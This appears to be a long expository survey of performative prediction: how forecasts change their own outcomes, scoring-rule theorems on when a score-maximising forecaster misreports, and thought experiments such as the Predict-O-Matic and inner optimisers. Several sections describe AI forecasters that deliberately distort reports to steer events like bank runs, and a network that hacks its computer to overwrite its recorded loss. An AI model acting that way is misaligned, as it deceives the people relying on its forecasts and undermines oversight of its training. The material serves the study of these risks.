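Real platforms often influence their users heavily, so a theorem that covers only weak influence leaves out many of the cases people worry about. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes up strong influence with a simple model. A video's watch time is the sum of a part that depends on its quality, which he calls the stable signal, and a part proportional to the platform's own prediction, since the platform promotes what it expects people to watch:

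average watch time = signal strength × quality + feedback × prediction

Hardt also lets engineers add a penalty for large predictions, a standard technique called *regularisation*. Minimising the squared error plus this penalty gives a simple rule for each round:

new prediction = (signal strength × quality + feedback × old prediction) / (1 + penalty)

If the predictions settle, their final value is quality × signal strength / (1 + penalty − feedback). They settle from every starting point exactly when the absolute value of the feedback is less than 1 + penalty. The table shows three cases with a signal strength of 1 and a first prediction of zero, with predictions given as multiples of the video's quality.

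| Case | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback 0.5, no penalty | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
| Feedback 2, no penalty | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | None |
| Feedback 2, penalty 4 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.312 | 0.325 | 1/3 |

With feedback of 0.5, the platform ends up predicting twice the video's quality, and people do watch for that long. With feedback of 2, each round more than doubles the prediction, so it grows without limit. A penalty of 4 stops this growth. In the 2020 theorem's terms, the penalty increases the loss's curvature, so retraining can converge despite stronger feedback.

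The stabilised prediction is no longer correct, though. When the platform predicts one third of the quality, the actual watch time is 1 + 2 × 1/3, or five thirds, of the quality, five times the prediction. The ranking is still correct. If one video has a quality of three minutes and another of six, the platform predicts one minute and two, people watch for five minutes and ten, and the better video still comes first. Hardt says explicitly that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. This may be enough for a platform that only needs to rank videos, but someone who wants a probability of war needs the number to be right.

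Without the penalty, the self-consistent forecast would be even worse. With feedback of 2, it is −1 times the quality, since 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. This forecast would rank the best video last, although the model can't be taken literally there because watch times can't be negative. With feedback of 1, no forecast is self-consistent.

In one of Hardt's examples, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the model's own ranking and 10% on the item's quality. Retraining still settles on quality, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 95% of it takes 29 rounds. The result also depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and feedback of 0.5, perhaps because its title attracts clicks whenever people see it, while another has a quality of 1.5 and no feedback. Without a penalty, retraining settles on 2 for the first and 1.5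 for the second, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's formulas for uneven feedback allow such reversals.

Engineers can use the same model to measure how much a predictor affects its target. Successive changes in the prediction shrink or grow by a constant factor, which is the feedback divided by 1 + penalty. In the third row of the table, the prediction rises by 0.08 between rounds 1 and 2 and by 0.032 between rounds 2 and 3. The ratio is 0.4, and multiplying it by 1 + penalty, which is 5, gives the feedback of 2. Three successive models are therefore enough to estimate the effect if the response is linear and nothing else changes in the meantime.

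The analysis extends to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per round. This assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Earlier work that Hardt cites found that repeated training on generated text can make models degenerate.

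### Worlds that also change by themselves

In practice, something else usually changes in the meantime. House-price forecasts affect house prices, but so do interest rates. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model each round's data as a mixture of a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that changes independently of it.

The outside part of the data dilutes the model's influence. If it always makes up at least half of the data, retraining tolerates twice as much sensitivity as the 2020 theorem allows. But the outside part can also move the stable model from one round to the next, and retraining lags behind because it always fits the previous round's data. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total loss from this lag is at most a constant plus a fixed multiple of the total distance the stable model moves. A house-price model retrained this way can keep up with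 slow changes in interest rates, but just after a sudden jump it will still be fitted to data from before the jump.

### Randomised forecasts

The doctor's patient had no correct forecast because the response jumped at 20%. Perdomo (2025) shows that a forecaster can overcome this problem by randomising. His standard is *calibration*, which requires that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. He proves that forecasters can get as close to this standard as they like, however outcomes respond to forecasts. They do this by running an existing calibration algorithm for many rounds and then picking at random among the rules it used.

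For the patient, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 20% or 19.9%. Half of such patients would then get treatment and have a 10% risk, while the rest would go without and have a 30% risk. On average 20% would fall ill, almost exactly as forecast. Checking the two groups separately would show that each forecast is wrong by about 10 percentage points, but a check that groups nearly equal forecasts together would not detect the error.

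These forecasts are accurate on average but bad for the patients. Publishing 20% for everyone would steer all of them into treatment and cut the illness rate to 10%. It would also reduce the expected squared penalty from 0.16 to 0.10, even though the published figure would be double the true risk. Insisting on calibration would leave half of the patients untreated.

Perdomo's own example makes a similar point about accuracy alone. An event's true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50% and just over 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but receives a penalty of about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. A forecast of 0% makes the event happen only 1% of the time, for a penalty of 0.01, and a forecast of 100% makes it happen 99% of the time, for the same penalty.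 Perdomo concludes that forecasters must steer outcomes to perform well in such settings. But the penalty is the same whether they bring the event about or prevent it, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to choose the outcome people want.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that engineers can always find a stable mixture of models, however strongly or abruptly people respond to the predictions. Engineers draw a model at random from the mixture each time they need a prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average penalty on the data that the mixture produced.

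The proof uses *no-regret* algorithms, which update a model round by round and, over time, do about as well on average as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. If engineers save every version and later pick one at random, this guarantee nearly matches the definition of a stable mixture. In the example where ordinary retraining alternated between 0 and 1, the models from such an algorithm cluster around one half.

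The method needs many deployments, and these are often the limiting factor. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a faster procedure for convex losses. The number of deployments it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and only slowly with the accuracy required. The paper also shows that when influence is weak enough for the 2020 theorem to apply, engineers can average the mixture's parameters into one stable model.

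### Self-consistency without a goal

These theorems bear on goalless prediction because they show that a forecast can make itself come true without anything aiming at that result. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose an applicant has an 8% chance of default at the lowest interest rate, and each point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add 0.6 points to that chance. If the bank starts by predicting 8%, 12.8% of such applicants default. It retrains to predict 12.8%, and 15.7% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 20%. The forecast then matches the bank's records, so refitting the model to them gives the same answer.

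More than half of the risk comes from the bank's own pricing, but an analyst who saw only those records could easily conclude that the applicants had been that risky all along. The procedure produced this result without ever comparing 20% defaults with 8% and choosing between them. A predictor can therefore do this kind of damage without having a goal, and finding that its forecasts have come to match the outcomes they helped cause is not evidence that it has one.

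## Theorems on what a score-maximising forecaster would report

The lender's retraining procedure never compared one default rate with another. A forecaster that made such comparisons and picked the report with the best expected score would behave differently, and Oesterheld and colleagues work out what it would report. They assume that the forecaster knows the response function, which describes how people will react to each report, and that the people who pay for the forecast do not. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, because the forecaster then still believes it after publishing it.

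One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual chance of a run becomes

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term vanishes at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those are the three honest reports. The paper uses the function only to show that several can exist, but it also determines how well each report would score. Under the *quadratic score*, the forecaster receives twice the probability it gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it reported. With two outcomes, this equals 1 minus twice the Brier penalty, so the expected score is

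1 − 2R(1 − R) − 2(p − R)²

where R is short for R(p). The first subtraction is the loss from the event's unpredictability, and the second is the loss from the report's inaccuracy.

| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance | Lost to unpredictability | Lost to inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.151 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.180 | 0 | 0.820 |
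| 60% | 60% | 0.480 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.180 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The highest-scoring report is that a run is certain. It overstates the danger by 5.4 percentage points, but it makes a run so likely that the forecaster loses little on the outcome. The best low report, about 3%, is also false and scores lower. A forecaster that maximised only this score would therefore probably cause a run, although an honest report of 10% would have left the bank fairly safe.

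### Why extreme forecasts score better

The honest report of 60% does much worse than the other two because an event with a 60% chance is hard to predict. Every strictly proper scoring rule favours some honest reports over others in this way. Gneiting and Raftery showed in 2007 that each such rule corresponds to a strictly convex curve G(p), which gives the expected score of an honest report when the event's chance is p. Between any two of its points, a strictly convex curve lies below the straight line joining them, so a fixed point between two others always scores worse than at least one of them. The best honest report is therefore the highest or the lowest one available.

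If the rule treats both outcomes alike, as the quadratic and logarithmic scores do, the curve is lowest at 50% and rises equally on either side. The forecaster then prefers the fixed point further from 50%. It is indifferent between fixed points at 10% and 90%, even though the difference matters to the bank's depositors.

An asymmetric rule can favour one outcome. Suppose an employer uses the Brier score but adds a bonus of one point whenever the bank survives. If the forecaster can't affect the bank, the bonus doesn't change which report is best, so the rule is still strictly proper. If the forecaster can affect the bank, the bonus gives it a reason to keep the bank open. With the response function above, the best report becomes about 2%, and the chance of a run is then 8%. The same bonus for a run would have the opposite effect. Employers who know which outcome is good can use this, but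 doing so deliberately gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome.

### Why the best report is almost never honest

Suppose a forecaster could honestly publish 90%. If it published 91% instead, the actual chance would be 90.6%. The inaccuracy would lower its score by 0.00003, but the run would also become easier to predict, which would raise its score by 0.010, more than 300 times as much.

This happens at nearly every fixed point, because the cost of a small inaccuracy grows with its square while the gain from influence grows in direct proportion. As p rises, the expected score changes at the rate

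G″(p) × (R(p) − p) + G′(p) × R′(p)

Here G′ is the slope of the curve G, G″ is the rate at which that slope increases, and R′ is how much the actual chance moves per unit change in the report. The first term favours moving the report towards the actual chance, while the second favours moving the actual chance towards whichever outcome would give the forecaster a higher score. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so an honest report can be best only if the second is zero too. This happens only if the report has no influence at that exact point or if G is flat there, which for a symmetric rule means a report of 50%.

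Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability is zero that the best-scoring report is both honest and strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that probability is the only honest report (the only fixed point) but another report scores better. Designers therefore cannot make a score-maximising forecaster safe just by using it where the only fixed point is harmless.

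A trader with a large holding faces the same temptation. Suppose she owns 100 contracts that each pay $1 if the bank fails, and she thinks it has a 90% chance of failing. Somebody offers her one more at 92 cents. If her purchase makes other people panic, the chance rises to 91%. She expects to lose a cent on the new contract, but the other 100 are now worth a dollar more in total. She therefore buys it, and other people can no longer infer what she believes from the price she paid.

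A forecaster scored by a symmetric proper scoring rule has a stake in the outcome whenever it reports anything other than 50%. If it reports a 90% chance of a run, its quadratic score is 0.98 if there is a run and −0.62 if there isn't. It therefore scores 1.6 points more if the run happens, and this difference grows as its report becomes more confident.

### How inaccurate the best report can be

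The same formula limits the error. If a report strictly between 0 and 1 is best, the two terms must cancel, which gives

|p − R(p)| = |R′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

At 0 or 1, the right-hand side is an upper limit. For the quadratic score, the last ratio is the distance between the report and 50%, so the error is at most half the strength of the influence. The biased coin described earlier fits the formula exactly. Its influence was a quarter, and its best report of 70% was 20 points from 50% and wrong by 5 points.

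Under the logarithmic score, the ratio is at most about 0.22, so the largest possible error is less than half as big. The rule also deters complete certainty, because a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. But a run on the bank is still likely, since the best report is about 97% and the resulting chance of a run is 94%.

A forecaster can make only a small error and still have a large effect on the outcome. In another of the paper's examples, the only honest report is 80%, but each point taken off the forecast takes 0.97 points off the actual chance. A report of 0% then leaves an actual chance of only 2.4%. Under the quadratic score, that report scores 0.952, compared with 0.68 for the honest one. The forecaster is wrong by only 2.4 points, so it would do very well in an audit that checked only accuracy, yet it has lowered the event's probability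 by almost 78 points compared with the honest report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule can exclude such large shifts as the influence of the forecast approaches one point of actual chance per point of forecast.

### Better accuracy at the price of uneven stakes

With two outcomes, designers can make the error in the best report as small as they like by choosing a scoring rule for which G′/G″ is small enough. For example, if G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so they can shrink it by raising K.

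But under this rule, the penalty for a given misreport is proportional to e^(Kp), so it is far larger when the true chance is two thirds than when it is one half. The table shows the ratio between those two penalties when the true chance can move by up to one point for each point the report moves.

| Largest error allowed | K | Cost of a misreport at 2/3 relative to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20 | 28 |
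| 2 points | 50 | 4,200 |
| 1 point | 100 | 17 million |

An employer who paid a human expert this way might have to offer millions of dollars for accurate probabilities near two thirds and a few cents for those near one half. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a small guaranteed error has stakes that vary exponentially, even among probabilities between a quarter and three quarters, so a different curve would not avoid the problem.

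The exponential rule also lets the forecaster choose between fixed points. The rule's curve rises all the way from 0 to 1, so if p is the chance of a run, the forecaster will report very close to 90% and cause a run almost that often. Its report would be nearly honest, but it would still have chosen the worse outcome to improve its score.

### Why three outcomes are harder

With more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecaster can then misstate one part of its forecast to change another part, which it reports truthfully.

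Suppose a bank may survive, fail, or need a government rescue. Depositors take comfort if the forecast makes a rescue look more likely than a failure. The actual chance of survival is 60% plus a quarter of the gap between the reported chances of rescue and failure, and the remaining probability always divides equally between the two. The only honest forecast is 60% survival, 20% failure and 20% rescue, which scores 0.44 under the quadratic rule. The best one scores 0.465:

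| | Survival | Failure | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 66% | 5% | 29% |
| Actual chances | 66% | 17% | 17% |

The figure for survival is correct, but only because the forecaster lied about the other two. An employer who noticed this could choose a scoring rule that didn't reward this lie, but the theorem shows that under some other response function the new rule would also reward lying.

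The proof represents every three-outcome forecast as a point in a triangle, and the expected score of that forecast when honest as the height above that point. Contour lines join forecasts that have the same expected score when honest.

1. For any strictly proper rule the surface is bowl-shaped, and some stretch of contour on it bends only gently. Along that stretch the uphill direction hardly changes.
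2. One can choose a response function under which moving the report sideways, along the contour, moves the actual probabilities uphill.
3. A nearly honest report can't go far sideways, so the actual probabilities stay at or below the contour. Its score is no higher than the contour's height.
4. A report further along the contour moves the actual probabilities above it. The sideways error costs little there, so this less honest report scores more.

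With two outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line, so a forecast cannot move sideways. For weak influence, the proof shows that an error of at least about 1.3% of the influence's strength is unavoidable. The true minimum may be higher, but the theorem does not show that it is large.

### Simulated worlds

To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. For every outcome, they drew at random the probabilities that would follow if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. If a forecast spread its probability over several outcomes, the resulting probabilities were the average of those draws, weighted by the forecast. They computed the best report under the Brier score for 948 of the worlds, having stopped the other 52 runs because they took more than two minutes.

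The best report was on average 0.100 away from the actual probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, so a forecast that wrongly shifted 7 points from one outcome to another would have an error of about 0.1. The median error was 0.076. Error correlated with the strength of influence (0.31) and slightly more with the fixed point's distance from an even split (0.41).

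The reports that score best in these worlds are thus often noticeably wrong, and the theorem's exceptions are not the usual case. The averages are a poor guide to the size of the problem in practice, though. The line the researchers fitted to their results implies an average influence of about 0.56, on a scale where 1 means that some change in the forecast moves the outcome by the same amount. Few published forecasts are likely to influence their outcomes that much.

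### Scoring only the error

Another approach is to make the forecast conditional on what people do, as climate scientists do with emissions, so that people's reactions don't change the target. Boeken and colleagues show that this is not enough if the forecast affects which condition comes about. A forecaster who finds Route A hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there. Drivers then take Route B, where the forecast is correct, so nobody tests the false forecast for Route A.

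Their numerical version also works for a doctor choosing between two treatments. Patients recover 50% of the time with the first and 25% with the second, and the doctor picks whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor picks the first, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it instead forecasts 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the doctor picks the second, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The forecast for the treatment patients receive is accurate, but half as many of them recover.

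Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general prevent this. One remedy they describe is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the patients do, with a smaller reward for accuracy. This gives the forecaster the same goal as the doctor. It works if the doctor chooses treatments based on the forecast and the treatments differ in effect by at least a known amount. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes several forecasters compete.

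Their other remedy removes the reward for predictability. The expected Brier penalty includes the event's own uncertainty, q(1 − q), where q is the event's actual chance. If the employer could subtract this, only the squared error would remain, and the penalty would be zero at every fixed point. The newspaper's forecaster would then have no reason to prefer any one of 10%, 60% and 90% to the others.

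The employer doesn't know q, but can estimate the error from repeated outcomes. If n events follow the same forecast p, and a share s of them happen, then

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

equals the squared error on average, even for n as small as 2. A clinic that gives the same forecast to many similar patients could use this formula. A newspaper forecasting a single bank run could not, because it would see only one outcome. And a forecaster with no preference between 10% and 90% might still publish 90%. The rule removes one reason for causing a run without adding a reason to avoid it.

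### Holding the outcome fixed

A procedure for choosing the report can also remove the preference by treating the actual chance as fixed. In the formula for how the expected score changes, this keeps the first term, which rewards accuracy, and deletes the second, which rewards influence. Programmers call the deletion a *stop-gradient*, after an instruction in machine-learning software that treats a quantity as constant when working out how to adjust a model.

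Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe the result as a game between two parts of a forecaster. One part picks the report that best matches the current belief, and the other updates the belief to account for the effect of that report. If the report and the belief differ, at least one part has a reason to change, so the game can settle only at a fixed point, where the two agree.

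Under plain retraining, if the newspaper starts by publishing 50%, it observes runs 47.6% of the time, publishes that, and drifts down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, it observes 71.8% and drifts up to 90%. Any start below 60% leads to 10% and any start above it leads to 90%, while a start at exactly 60% stays there only until the first small error. Retraining never reaches the best-scoring report of 100%, and whether it ends with a 90% chance of a run depends only on the starting point.

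**No-regret learning.** A forecaster's *regret* is again its shortfall against a rival, but this rival knows the actual chance after each forecast is published. The rival is scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's own reports produced. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if average error does.

Suppose the newspaper covers a long series of identical banks and always publishes 100%. A rival who reported 94.6% on the same banks would score 0.898 to the newspaper's 0.892, so the newspaper's regret is about 0.006 per bank. If it always published the honest forecast of 90%, it would score 0.82 but have no regret, since nobody could have done better on those banks. Other researchers define regret by letting each rival face the outcomes that its own reports would have caused. Under that definition, the honest newspaper has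 a regret of 0.072, and only a forecaster that steers outcomes to maximise its score has none. A learning algorithm called "no-regret" may therefore be honest or manipulative, depending on which definition its designers used.

**Markets of small traders.** Influence matters less to each forecaster if many of them share it. In the model that Treutlein and Hudson describe, the public forecast is an average of traders' reports, weighted by each trader's capital. A trader with 1% of the capital has 1% of the market's influence, so her best report is at most a hundredth as far from the truth as the earlier limit allows. With the quadratic score, if each one-point change in the public forecast changes the event's probability by one point, the limit is half a percentage point for her and 50 points for a lone forecaster.

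The public forecast is then also close to a fixed point, although the model does not determine which one. If a few traders hold much of the capital, they can still distort the public forecast, and the small traders' own reports will be more accurate than the market's. The model also assumes that everyone knows the response function and that traders care only about their scores. A trader who would profit elsewhere from the bank's failure has a reason to push the forecast up, however small her share of the capital.

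### Whether training would produce a maximiser

All the results about dishonest reports assume a forecaster that already maximises its expected score and accounts for its own influence. They do not show that training produces such a forecaster. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a model trained only on historical data, like the market model described earlier, may never learn to steer outcomes.

Training on live outcomes doesn't necessarily reward steering either. Like the recommender's nightly retraining, the usual method takes each outcome as given when it adjusts the model, so on average the adjustment contains only the accuracy term. This leads to a fixed point under suitable conditions. The theorems can't rule out that a trained model will optimise for something different on new questions.

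Small changes to the training method bring the influence term back. A *policy gradient*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, tries varied reports and makes those that scored well more likely. If a report of 100% causes runs and scores 0.892, the method will favour it, even without a model of why it scored well. A model that learns to estimate the score of every possible report and publishes the one with the highest estimate will also favour that report. Choosing between learning algorithms by their live scores can have the same effect, as with the firm that compared ten market models.

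## Thought experiments about predictors that steer without being rewarded for it

Training a forecaster on past data doesn't reward it for changing outcomes, whereas training it with a policy gradient or in a contest between models on live results does. Several researchers have still asked whether a system trained only for accuracy on past data could produce forecasts that manipulate people, and they have argued mostly from imagined cases. One coherent case is enough to refute the claim that such training makes manipulation impossible. But these cases can't show how likely manipulation is, because each assumes a particular way of computing answers that real training may not produce.

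### Tool AI and the search for an answer

The Singularity Institute, a research group, expected that a very capable AI would act on the world to maximise some quantity. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the group had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can ignore that route, and nothing in the software's design favours tricking her.

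On his account, tools and agents both start by calculating the action that would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences. Programmers who can separate the two steps can choose which kind of system to build.

Researchers at the institute replied that displaying a plan also involves choices. Nobody can read the billions of chess positions behind a computer's recommended move, so a tool has to select a shorter explanation. If it selects the one it predicts will leave the user with the most accurate beliefs, it is choosing its words for their effect on a person. Such a system might tell a patient that his illness will certainly kill him, because he would then give up treatment and the forecast would come true.

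The two sides were imagining different computations, like those of the plain and scheming weather models described earlier. Only the scheming kind compares futures that depend on its own answer. Google Maps searches over routes, but in Karnofsky's description it takes the likely traffic as given.

Defenders of tool AI thought that designers would have to add that comparison deliberately, and that it would take considerable computing power. Critics thought that a general predictor might account for its own influence anyway, as it would for any other fact about the world. It would then need some way to predict its answer before it had finished computing. It could start from a blank answer, predict what would happen if it gave that answer, treat the prediction as its new answer, and repeat.

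Repeatedly revising a prediction to account for its own effects can fail to produce a stable answer. Suppose people ask whether humanity will survive past 2100. If the answer is yes, they abandon their precautions and die in a disaster, but if it is no, they take precautions and survive, so the procedure alternates between yes and no forever. A programmer could fix this by making the system try every possible answer until it finds one that would still be true after publication. Although she asked only for accuracy, the system would then rule out any future that an honest prediction of it would prevent.

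This kind of search for a fixed point works only if the prediction influences the outcome, but it needs no feedback, because the search happens while a finished model computes an answer. The model selects an answer because it is self-consistent and does not rank self-consistent answers by their consequences. If it stops at the first one it finds, the order of the search may determine whether a bank survives, although nobody chose the order for that purpose. A program that instead picked the fixed point with the best expected score would have a goal.

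*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents would be both more useful and more intelligent than tools, so people who relied on tools would lose out to people who used agents. That would give companies a reason to build agents, but it wouldn't turn a tool into one.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, returned to the problem in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about a machine that answers questions about the future and keeps adjusting itself to match what happens. An intern worries that several different forecasts might each come true if published, so the machine will have to choose between them somehow. An engineer replies that the machine doesn't treat its answer as separate from the event it expects to observe.

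A mathematician then points out that the machine learns only by moving its outputs towards what they should have been. This differs from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour gets it more reward. The machine might therefore never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, and could keep cycling between forecasts instead.

An economist compares the machine to a prediction market whose traders are its internal sub-models. A trader profits by being right when the market is wrong, so she can gain by causing surprises. If the market puts the chance of a factory fire at 5%, she can buy contracts at 5 cents and set the fire herself. A sub-model might likewise gain weight by causing events its rivals failed to predict. Demski later wrote that he didn't particularly trust this argument, partly because a sub-model can influence the world only through the forecasts it is scored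 on.

The ending hints that part of the machine has learned to interfere with its own training. Demski didn't endorse any character's view, and said he meant the ending partly to show that none of them had got it right. The characters' arguments involve several mechanisms, which require different conditions.

### Drifting into a self-fulfilling forecast

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that such a machine would make self-fulfilling forecasts by default, and offered a prize for a clear account of how it might go wrong. He imagined a stock analyst who thinks that Acme's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so she looks for one that would still be true after people read it. Ordinary prediction doesn't include this check, so somebody would have to add it. Gradient descent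 on past data doesn't add it, because it takes the recorded outcomes as given.

Demski answered in the comments that a system can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without searching for one. Suppose a woman often asks the system what she will do next, and usually does what it predicts if she can see how. The forecasts make her behaviour more regular, the system learns the pattern, and its next forecasts make her behaviour more regular still. This process reaches a fixed point even though neither she nor the system is looking for one. If the system learns to anticipate the process, some of the convergence will happen inside a single computation, before she has read anything.

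Another commenter on John_Maxwell's post gave a simple model of this kind of drift. A machine predicts either A or B each round, choosing at random in proportion to how often each has happened. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. If engineers keep re-estimating the proportions from the latest records, A's share falls by 1% of its value each time. Starting from 50%, it drops to 18% after 100 re-estimates and 0.3% after 500.

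The machine ends up predicting B almost every time, and B almost always happens. It would do the same if B were a disaster. This mechanism needs influence and feedback but no selection. The procedure only copies the latest frequencies, and it happens to end at the more predictable outcome.

Lukas Finnveden, also in the comments, agreed with John_Maxwell about models that engineers train on old data and then freeze. But if engineers let a model forecast the future and adjusted it based on what happened, he expected training to favour models that find self-consistent answers. That is most plausible for an algorithm that tries random changes and keeps the ones that work, and less plausible for the usual gradient-based training.

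### Sub-models that make the future easier

A model might also give up some accuracy now to make later questions easier. Demski's essay *Partial Agency*, also from 2019, explains why ordinary training discourages this. The part of the model that loses accuracy through the manipulation gets no special credit for the easier questions, and other parts can benefit from them without losing any accuracy themselves.

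Suppose a predictor is a mixture of two sub-models. After each forecast, the training procedure multiplies each sub-model's weight by the probability that sub-model gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights so they add up to 100%. One sub-model is manipulative. On Mondays, it distorts its forecast in a way that makes Tuesday's outcome easy to predict.

| | Manipulative sub-model | Honest sub-model |
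|---|---|---|
| Probability given to Monday's outcome | 40% | 50% |
| Probability given to Tuesday's outcome | 90% | 90% |
| Product | 36% | 45% |

Without the manipulation, each would have given Tuesday's outcome only 50%, for a product of 25%. The manipulation therefore helps both, but it helps the honest one more. If the manipulator starts with 90% of the weight, it has 49% after ten weeks and 9% after twenty, when it has little effect on the published forecast.

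Demski makes the same argument about patterns inside a neural network, but allows for exceptions. One pattern might by chance both make the future easier to predict and exploit that, in which case it would keep the credit. The argument doesn't apply to a self-fulfilling forecast that scores well immediately, because there is no initial loss in score for a rival to avoid. It also doesn't cover training methods that copy or discard whole models according to their long-run scores, which researchers have tested in experiments.

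This mechanism needs influence, feedback, and a training process that favours a sub-model because of its effects. If it did work, the resulting system would count as having a goal in the behavioural sense, since it would produce distorted forecasts because of their effects.

### Goals learned inside the network

Demski warned that his argument about sub-models doesn't rule out an *inner optimiser*, a part of a network that pursues a goal of its own. Rival parts may not model its plan well enough to benefit from it. The inner optimiser could also give accurate answers throughout training and still have a goal that would make it behave differently later.

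In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai suggested that a network might learn the goal of making the computer's memory record a low penalty. Until it has learned enough about the computer, it can only do this by answering well. Later, it could output a string that exploits a software flaw, take control of the computer, and overwrite the record. Another commenter thought this very unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer and training tends to find simpler ones.

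An inner optimiser has a goal by definition and needs no feedback from deployment to pursue it. Its outputs don't have to influence what it predicts. A weather model of this kind could attack the computer without affecting the weather, so working in an isolated domain wouldn't make it safe. But the example assumes that training has produced such a goal, which is the part most in doubt for a weather model.

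### Belief in a forecaster that is always right

People also disagree about whether a predictor would recognise itself in its own picture of the world. John_Maxwell thought it would treat itself like any other object, much as a neuroscientist has to study brains to learn how her own works. Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models, and that if a model has to represent itself, it can save space by reusing the machinery it makes predictions with.

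A predictor that simulates itself faces a regress, because the simulated copy has to simulate another copy. John_Maxwell noticed that the regress might end in a fixed point by accident. Suppose the innermost copy runs out of computing power and returns a blank, and the biased coin described earlier lands heads 60% of the time when nobody publishes a forecast. The next copy out predicts 60%, the one after it 62.5%, then 63.1% and 63.3%. Retraining produced the same sequence, but here it happens within one answer and without feedback.

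He went on to argue that self-knowledge isn't necessary. A predictor need only believe that some forecaster, perhaps a rival company's system, is always right. Suppose it forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising whatever seems implausible:

1. The story says that a finance minister will consult the trusted forecaster and act on its advice.
2. A version in which the forecaster is wrong seems implausible, so the predictor changes the forecast to match the outcome.
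3. The minister now hears different advice and acts differently, so the outcome has to change too.
4. The revisions stop when the forecast and the outcome agree.

John_Maxwell later conceded that this might not always work, because fixing one part of the story could make another part less plausible. But a self-consistent story would still be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find it.

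Discarding stories can have a similar effect. Suppose the trusted forecaster will announce either that a currency will be devalued or that it will hold, and the predictor at first considers the two announcements equally likely. An announcement of devaluation makes traders sell and comes true 95% of the time, while an announcement that the currency will hold comes true half the time. If the predictor discards every story in which the forecaster is wrong, the forecaster announces devaluation in about 66% of the remaining stories. If the predictor then outputs the most plausible story, it will forecast devaluation.

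The predictor has favoured the announcement that is better at making itself true because of a mistaken belief about somebody else's reliability, not because it compared a devalued currency with a stable one and preferred the first. This mechanism needs no feedback and no goal, although the predictor can steer events only if its own forecast influences people.

A belief about a forecaster's motives could have worse effects. One commenter imagined a predictor that believes "the metal box on your desk" always makes the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. The box is in fact the predictor itself. Its owner asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a century. If he thinks they are unsafe, he will keep paper copies and need paperclips, so the predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest probability that would be accurate once he acted on it. It then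 gives that probability as its own forecast, and the forecast is correct.

The predictor's training didn't have to reward paperclips. But the predictor now gives answers because of the paperclips they lead to, so it has a goal in the behavioural sense, and holding its belief about the box has made that belief true. The example doesn't explain why a predictor would come to hold such a strange belief.

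### Looking several words ahead

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered systems that learn by predicting hidden parts of their data, such as the next word of a text. Training may score only the next word, but a good guess often depends on what comes later. For example, a viewer who realises that a commercial break is starting can predict the next image, and has also implicitly predicted the next few minutes.

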